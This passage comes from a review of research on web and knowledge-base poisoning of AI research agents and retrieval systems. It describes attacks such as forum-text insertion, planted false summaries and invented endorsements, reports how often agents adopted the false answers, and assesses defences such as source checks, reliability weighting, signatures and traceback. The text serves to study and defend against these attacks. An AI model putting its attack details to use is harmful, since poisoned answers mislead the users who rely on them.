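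After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of supplement forums said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forums' pages. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums. The altered text reached the agent for 22 percent of the questions, and 10 percent of the reports named a compound that does not exist.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a television investigation in March 2026 tested something similar on the live web. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published false reviews, rankings and testimonials. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. Unlike Bixonimania, which had no genuine pages to compete with, Apollo-9 was competing with real products.

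### Defences against WARP

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they examined stops the attack without making reports worse, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Blocking eight sites that host user-generated content removed the attack's route, and Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue, plausibly, that these scores miss the value of first-hand experience, but they did not measure that loss. Blocking a fixed list of sites would also fail to stop false text published elsewhere.

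Perplexity filters, which are meant to remove unnatural text, failed because the altered snippets had lower perplexity than ordinary forum posts. Such a filter would tend to discard the genuine posts instead.

The researchers also compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic, as expected, since the attack changes only a sentence or two. A real defender would not have the clean report to compare against.

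A language model could instead screen each user-generated snippet before the agent reads it. The researchers estimate that this would increase model calls by 7 to 11 percent, but they did not test how many attacks it would catch.

### DRNoise: one false summary against many records

DRNoise tests whether an agent will abandon a correct answer, which WARP does not. The benchmark, from *DRNOISE* (2026), has 100 tasks that an agent can solve from business records such as ledgers, rosters and compliance logs. Two separate sets of records lead to the answer, though no single record states it. Each agent attempts every task twice, the second time with one extra document that directly states a wrong answer.

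In one task, the agent must identify which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It has to match supplier codes to names, look up when the certificates expire and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. According to the records, the answer is Brindle Components. The false document is a short trade review that says Orison Fabrication met both conditions.

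The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often the model gave the false answer when the false document was present, among tasks it solved without that document.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
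| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four stronger models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost far less, but only because it could solve few of the tasks to begin with. Almost all the errors followed the false document. In the GPT-5.4 run that the researchers analysed in detail, 87 of the 88 wrong answers were the planted one. MiroFlow, another agent design using GPT-5.4, fell from 70 to 22 percent in a single run.

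The agents failed even though the correct information was available. In the same GPT-5.4 run, the agent retrieved at least one genuine record for every task. But it searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and the number of tasks for which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16.

Sometimes the agent had all the evidence it needed and still gave the false answer. In one task about April deliveries, its searches showed that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late. The agent saw the record of the late delivery twice but, after nine searches, still gave the false document's answer, Rook Machining. It had answered correctly after five searches when that document was absent.

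### Why a direct statement beats scattered evidence

To test whether directness mattered, the researchers replaced one set of records with a document that stated the correct answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12 to 63 percent. In another test, they gave the model all the records at once so that it did not have to search. It answered all the questions correctly without the false document and 91 percent of them with it.

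These results fit the earlier chain-of-evidence study, which found that models follow text that covers every part of a question. The trade review names a supplier and repeats both conditions from the question, while each genuine record covers only a small part of the question. An agent can find the false answer in one search but needs several searches to rule it out.

*DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model of this problem. Suppose an agent needs $m$ further searches to disprove the false answer and has a probability $s$ of stopping before each one. If it always rejects the false answer once it has disproved it, the probability that it gives the false answer is

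$$1-(1-s)^m$$

With $s=0.2$ and $m=5$, the probability is 67 percent, even though the agent would solve the task every time without the false document. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops by choice. The researchers did not estimate $s$ or $m$ for real agents. The Rook Machining case also shows that stopping early is only part of the problem.

The benchmark also gives false pages an unusual advantage, because no genuine document states the answer. If the question were when a famous bridge opened, many genuine web pages might give the date and contradict a false one. The large drops in accuracy probably apply best to work such as checking suppliers or company accounts, where someone has to piece the answer together.

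In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found a similar weakness using invented websites. They generated 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although several genuine articles supported the true claims. The agent made 6.6 searches and page requests per question, against 6.5 without the false article. People using the same search tool answered 93 percent of questions correctly with the false article present, but this was a small sample meant only to confirm that the answers could be found.

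### What the verification trials achieved

DRNoise also tested whether telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answer helped. A general instruction to check the answer against the retrieved evidence and keep searching raised accuracy from 12 to 28 percent. Specific instructions helped more. One warned that summaries might state an answer directly and told the model to trust the underlying records when the summaries conflicted with them. Accuracy rose to 67 percent, and the share of previously correct answers that switched to the false one fell from 84 to 20 percent. Requiring at least two supporting records raised accuracy to 64 percent.

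These specific instructions describe the trick that the benchmark uses, and the researchers present them as a test of whether the model could recover, not as a fair test of a defence. They show that much of the failure comes from how the agent decides it has enough evidence. The instructions would be less useful on the open web, where an attacker could publish false records as well as a false summary.

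Bi and colleagues found a similar limit in ten product-recommending agents. Prompts urging caution made them check more often, but agents that had already accepted an invented brand rarely corrected themselves after checking.

### Early and late exposure

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether further research corrects a false claim. They gave 100 research tasks to two open systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. No report adopted the false conclusion when there were no false documents, but an average of 54.7 percent did when there was one. The scoring counted only reports that endorsed the conclusion, and it matched human readers' judgments on 99.7 percent of a sample.

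The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2 percent when they arrived partway through, and 85.5 percent when they arrived just before it wrote the report. The lower rate for early documents supports the hope that further reading helps, but the agent may have lost or discarded them without recognising them as false. Some of WebThinker's records show it recalling early false evidence when it wrote the report, so the steering effect is real in some runs.

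Adding more false documents had little further effect. The average peaked at 61.0 percent with three and was slightly lower with five. Their position in the search results also made almost no difference, which casts some doubt on Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that agents rely too heavily on the top result. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position.

The apparent source mattered more. Zhu and colleagues found that false documents written as research papers succeeded 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for social media posts. In DRNoise, an anonymous forum post misled GPT-5.4 on 54 percent of the tasks it could otherwise solve, while a trade review misled it on 84 percent and an official audit report on 83 percent. The forum post also sounded less certain, which may explain part of the gap. The audit report did no better than the trade review in that test, so an ordinary-looking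 article seems to be enough to mislead the model.

### Agents that remain untested

The WARP attack ran only on open systems using GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The strongest models DRNoise tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both. Neither study tested an agent built on Claude.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial product. They uploaded false documents to Gemini Deep Research as files and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one false document and 54 percent when given three. However, an agent might reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a web page, so these rates may not apply to poisoned pages.

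None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested a poisoning attack on a commercial research product, such as OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research or Perplexity Deep Research, all the way from web page to final report. That full path is what matters most to users. The gap is partly due to ethics, since a full test would require publishing false information where the public could find it.

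### What a citation tells the reader

In one WARP example, the report recommends an invented restaurant and cites the altered Reddit page. A reader who opens the link will find the recommendation there, so the citation appears to confirm it. Citation laundering is easier to expose this way, because the cited source does not contain the claim. A careful reader might still look for a second source, because the Reddit link shows that the recommendation comes from a forum.

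The reader would first have to pick out that link. Gemini Deep Research cited an average of 29 pages per report in the WARP study, and Luo and colleagues warn that a false conclusion is harder to notice among dozens of correct citations.

High citation accuracy scores are little evidence that an agent's claims are true, because they measure only whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search.

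A link to the false trade review in DRNoise would help a reader even less. The review plainly names the wrong supplier, and the reader would need the delivery and certificate records to see the mistake. An agent that has accepted the review has little reason to cite those records, and may never have found them. Neither WARP nor DRNoise had people check finished reports, so how often a reader would notice the error is unknown.

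## Checking the links before an answer relies on them

Suppose a web page states that the county archive has confirmed 1913 as the year the bridge opened. The page is evidence only that its author wrote that sentence, which the author could have done without contacting the archive. To verify that the archive confirmed the date, a system needs information that the page's author does not control.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone can also fabricate a note about where a claim came from if the note is written as ordinary text. It recommends attaching the source to each claim as structured data, so that a program can look the source up and check whether it supports the claim.

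### One false claim through five checks

Suppose the false page reaches the top five along with two other pages that also give 1913. The system drafts an answer that gives 1913 and cites an encyclopedia. Before releasing it, the system could check the following, in this order.

**Who could write to the collection?** The page comes from a site that anyone can edit, and nothing records who added the sentence. The page therefore has no authority of its own, though the date could still be correct.

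**Does the named body exist?** The county archive exists, so the claim passes this check. The first bixonimania paper would have failed it because its lead author's university was invented. An attacker can pass by naming a real institution.

**Does the institution's own record contain the statement?** The system searches the archive's catalogue at an address it already has, because a link on the page could lead to an imitation site. The catalogue gives 1931 and mentions no review, so the endorsement fails the check. If the archive had no online catalogue, the system could conclude only that the endorsement was unconfirmed.

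**Does the cited page support the claim?** The encyclopedia also gives 1931, so it does not support the claim. In Guo's test, an automated version of this check caught most laundered citations but raised many false alarms.

**Are the agreeing sources independent?** The other two pages appeared in the same week as the first and cite only that page, so they add no independent evidence for its claim.

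It matters that the system checks links before counting sources. If it counted first, it would find three pages for 1913 and perhaps only one retrieved page for 1931. The checks show that 1913 rests on one anonymous statement, while the archive's own record supports 1931.

A failed check also has to affect the answer. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that models can detect contradictions in retrieved evidence and still act on the poisoned claim. Their defence controls how information moves through the system rather than relying on detection alone. Across five datasets, it lowered attack success by 92.4 percent relative to an undefended system. In the bridge example, removing the failed endorsement from the prompt would be safer than leaving it there with a warning.

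### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much several agreeing reports should raise confidence in a claim. For a claim $H$ and reports $E_1,\dots,E_n$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid H)}{P(E_i\mid \neg H)}$$

The left side is the odds that the claim is true given the reports, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing them. Each remaining fraction is how many times more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying these fractions is valid only if the reports are independent of each other given whether the claim is true.

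Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true before anyone reports it, or odds of 1 to 9. Each genuine report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9 | 88% |
| Three copies of one report | 1/9 × 4 = 4/9 | 31% |
| Endorsements written by the claimant | 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 | 10% |

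A report and its copies count as one piece of evidence, because the copies would repeat the report whether or not it was true. Endorsements that the claimant wrote don't count as evidence, because an attacker would write them whether or not the claim was true.

A system rarely knows whether its sources copied one another, and even a small chance that they did makes a large difference. Suppose each source reports the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives the same ratio of four. If there is a 10 percent chance that all three reports are copies, the probability that the claim is true falls from 88 to 69 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it falls to 41 percent. The drop is steep because three independent sources would seldom all make the same false report, so if the claim is false, their agreement probably comes from copying.

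This calculation also shows a drawback of requiring several sources. A true new finding usually begins with one report, and with these numbers it would reach only 31 percent. A system that required three independent sources would reject a real drug recall on the day the regulator announced it. It would do better to confirm that the regulator published the claim, then report it and name its single source.

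### Estimating the reliability of a source

The calculation above treats all sources as equally informative. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a method called RA-RAG that weights them by their past accuracy. The system answers the question separately from each source's documents and chooses the answer with the highest total weight:

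$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{u}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=u)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer from source $i$, $v_i$ is that source's weight, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if that answer is $u$ and 0 otherwise.

RA-RAG sets the weights without human fact-checkers. It starts by giving every source a weight of 1 and answering a set of test questions by vote. It then calculates $\hat{w}_i$, the share of each source's answers that matched the winning ones, and sets the source's new weight to $v_i=N\hat{w}_i-1$. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

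In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the eighth season of *Shameless* returns. Two of six sources give November 2018, one gives the correct answer, November 2017, and three give no answer, so 2018 wins a plain vote. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and the correct source at 0.89. These estimates produce total weights of about 1.5 for 2018 and 4.3 for 2017, so RA-RAG gives the right answer.

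Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources. In the hardest test, up to seven of nine sources gave mostly false information. Plain voting became much less reliable once there were more than four such sources, while RA-RAG still performed well.

That result probably depends on the bad sources not coordinating. Suppose three of five sources belong to one attacker and always give the same false answers. Their answers win the first vote on every test question, so RA-RAG estimates their reliability at 1 and gives each a weight of 4. The two honest sources get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, and repeating the process leaves these values unchanged. An attacker could also answer the test questions truthfully and lie only about the target question.

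The researchers then estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X by checking their claims against Google News.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% | 93.2% |
| News account | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% | 79.5% |

The estimates are good, but the method did worst on the news account, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to a lack of other reports on recent events. A source that publishes true information first could therefore score lower than one that repeats what others have confirmed. This favours established outlets on widely covered subjects. Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that there are too few references on specialised topics for cross-checking.

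A reliable source can also suddenly start publishing false information, for example after someone hacks its account, and RA-RAG would not detect this until its next update. A score for a whole website does not reveal a single altered page either. In WARP, the attacker added text to existing forum threads, and those threads would have kept their site's score.

Consulting every source is expensive. With 1,000 sources, RA-RAG made 1,000 model calls per question, which cost about 10 cents with GPT-4o-mini. A faster version consulted only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. It averaged fewer than nine calls per question and cost less than a tenth of a cent, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

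Other measures of authority are easier to calculate but less closely tied to accuracy. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise authoritative sources, uses PageRank, which scores websites by the links they receive. This measures prominence, and a prominent site can be wrong. The AuthGR method scores a page's text and appearance, including its layout and advertisements. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) argues that attackers can design pages to score well on such measures, so systems must assess the publisher too.

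The main RA-RAG experiments did not include invented endorsements. RA-RAG bases a source's weight on its record, so an endorsement inside a document should not change that weight. But if a reliable site copied the endorsement in good faith, the false claim would gain that site's high weight.

### Detecting copies

The simplest way to handle copying is to find documents with nearly the same wording or vectors and count each group as one source. This would help with the preference for repeated text that Schuster and colleagues found, but it wouldn't detect three differently worded pages by the same attacker. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which documents with varied wording got past filters based on vector similarity without losing their combined influence.

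Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared wording. Suppose two sites each give the right date 90 percent of the time and otherwise give one of ten equally likely wrong dates. If they work independently, they will give the same wrong date once in 1,000 cases. If one copies the other, this will happen once in 10 cases, or 100 times as often. A shared correct date is only 1.1 times as likely with copying as without it. A defender could look for shared errors by comparing two established sites on many known facts, but an attacker's new pages may contain only one relevant claim and have no history to compare.

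Comparing documents takes little computation if the system compares only the top five. CoordGuard took about 33 milliseconds per question. Comparing every pair in the Natural Questions knowledge base would take about 3.6 trillion comparisons, although an index can avoid most of them. Copy detection appears to be the least tested of these defences, and there seems to be no published test of it on documents with invented endorsements.

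Sources can also depend on one another without copying. Xu (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the example of a product review by a site that earns commission from the manufacturer. The measurements may be accurate, but an answer that presents them as independent misleads the reader. Xu proposes a check between retrieval and generation that can pass a page, add context about its interests, exclude it or send it to a person. Adding context would also suit a new finding with only one source.

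### Signed records

A digital signature could show whether an endorsement is genuine. The archive would sign its records with a secret key, and anyone could use the matching public key to check that the archive had signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. An attacker without the secret key could still write "according to the county archive" but could not produce a valid signature.

A signature proves where a text came from but not that it is true. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) studies signed packages of documents for devices that work offline. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a poisoned package with a valid signature passed every check. An insider or an attacker who controls the publishing process could produce such a package.

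The paper also identifies a problem specific to RAG. These packages contain ready-made vectors along with the text, and the signature does not show that the vectors match the text. An attacker could sign a package that pairs harmless documents with vectors chosen to steer retrieval. The device could check the vectors by recomputing them, but computing them for 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer.

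Signatures also help little if the system discards them while processing documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that vector databases often store little information about trust, and says future systems should preserve provenance from the first import to the final answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer citations in their retrieval products, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the document collections. The models generate the citations, so nothing binds a citation securely to its source.

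### Controlling who may add documents

A private knowledge base can avoid some of these problems by accepting only approved documents. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested this on official guidance about UK building standards. The system kept a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash for each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The retrieval filter withheld text from any document not on the list.

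Without a defence, five poisoned passages per question produced the attacker's figure for 33 of 150 questions. The manifest filter was the most useful defence because it removed unapproved text with no measurable loss of accuracy in its main configuration, although a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points. A defence that checked whether the cited evidence supported the answer lowered attack success mainly by refusing to answer 69 to 80 percent of the poisoned questions, and it reduced accuracy without an attack by up to 74 points.

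The filter also missed some text. LightRAG, the software in the experiment, turns documents into a graph of entities and relationships, and the generator reads descriptions from this graph as well as the original text. The descriptions did not record which document they came from, so the filter could not remove them. In the thesis, the wording of a genuine amendment left off the manifest still reached the generator for 14 of 16 questions. Poisoned text could reach it the same way, so write control has to apply before the system builds its index.

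The thesis also includes one of the few tests that resemble an invented endorsement. The attacker fabricated notices of official amendments, and the system repeated them in all 18 answers. The figures in these answers were often correct, so a test that scored only the figures would have missed the problem. The hash in a manifest shows only that a file matches the approved copy, so a manifest can exclude a fabricated notice only if whoever maintains it confirms amendments with the government before approving the file.

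Trusted collections can also contain false documents. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) notes that the medical database PubMed has included fraudulent publications, and the bixonimania citation in *Cureus* passed the journal's normal checks. A curated collection also cannot cover every question, as *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out. A service could use its curated collection first and label anything from the open web as unverified, but the web material would still need the other checks.

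### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a false answer gets through, the operator can try to find the documents that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics for this purpose. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system retrieves the top five documents again and uses a language model to judge whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. It sets aside the documents that do and retrieves more until it has found five that do not.

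RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of texts correctly in tests with PoisonedRAG and instruction injection. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of genuine texts and missed at most 3.2 percent of poisoned ones. When the attacker hid the correct answer inside the poisoned text, accuracy was still at least 96.4 percent. This suggests that RAGForensics may also detect attacks such as CorruptRAG, which also mention the correct answer. But the experiments used at least five poisoned texts per question and did not include single-document attacks such as AuthChain.

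RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe, first decides how far down the ranking to search. It gives the generator the documents ranked 1 to 5, then those ranked 6 to 10, and so on. The search stops once only half of these groups reproduce the false answer. If the first five documents about the bridge lead to 1913 and the next five don't, RAGOrigin examines those ten. It then gives each document $u$ a responsibility score:

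$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

$ES$ is the vector similarity between the document and the question. $SC$ measures how well a language model can predict the question from the document, and $GC$ measures how well it can predict the false answer. The bars mean that RAGOrigin has put the three measures on a common scale. RAGOrigin then divides the documents into two clusters by score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

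For attacks that aim at a false answer, RAGOrigin was only slightly more accurate than RAGForensics, at 98 to 100 percent compared with 95 to 99 percent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The difference was larger for attacks that make the system refuse to answer. These still succeeded 55 to 97 percent of the time after the operator removed the texts that RAGForensics had flagged, but never after the operator removed those flagged by RAGOrigin. Tracing one error with RAGOrigin took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre graphics processors and cost at most 0.04 cents in model fees.

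Because RAGOrigin always labels one cluster as poisoned, the operator must first establish that poisoning caused the error. RAGForensics tests this by removing the flagged documents and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, it attributes the error to the model. Both methods rely on someone noticing and reporting the false answer, so they protect later users but not the first one. Causal source verification, the defence against CiteShade, runs before the user sees the answer.

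Neither method can show whether a document's author was dishonest. If a chatbot had retrieved both the bixonimania preprint and the *Cureus* article, a trace could reasonably have flagged both, although the *Cureus* article had apparently repeated the claim in good faith. The operator would still have to follow the citation back to its origin.

None of the nine attacks in RAGOrigin's main comparison is built around invented endorsements. These endorsements may make little difference to tracing, because both methods check whether a document supports the reported answer, not whether it seems trustworthy. An AuthChain document states the target answer plainly, so it should be fairly easy to trace once someone reports the error.

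### What AuthChain's researchers recommend

*One Shot Dominance* makes four recommendations to defenders but tests none of them. Its defence experiments cover only InstructRAG and AstuteRAG.

The first recommendation is to compare new information with trusted sources before adding it to a knowledge base. This should catch a false date for a well-documented bridge, but it can't verify a new claim that those sources don't mention. He's manifest restricts which documents enter a collection without checking their facts, so it tests only part of the recommendation.

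The researchers also recommend that systems assess the evidence and where it came from, rather than rely on a statement's authority. Checking the source is necessary because AuthChain fabricates its evidence as well as its endorsement, so a model that judged only how convincing the evidence looked could still accept it.

Another proposal is to check new or authoritative claims on the internet in real time. In a test with Google News, RA-RAG judged 80 to 95 percent of claims correctly, which is some evidence that this can work. But those claims came from public figures and a news account, and the results are little evidence of how well it would work for a company's private records. A search can also return the attacker's own text, as a search for "bixonimania" would have in 2024.

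Finally, the researchers suggest watching for unusual patterns, such as repeated use of similar authoritative wording or groups of new documents that support one story. CoordGuard is a partial test of the second pattern. A single AuthChain document would not create such a group, but an attacker who targeted many questions might reuse similar authoritative wording.

The most direct test would add AuthChain documents that name real institutions to a knowledge base, then have a system look up each endorsement in the institution's own records. It would also need genuine endorsements, to measure how often the system rejects them because a record is incomplete or hard to find. Nobody appears to have published such a test.
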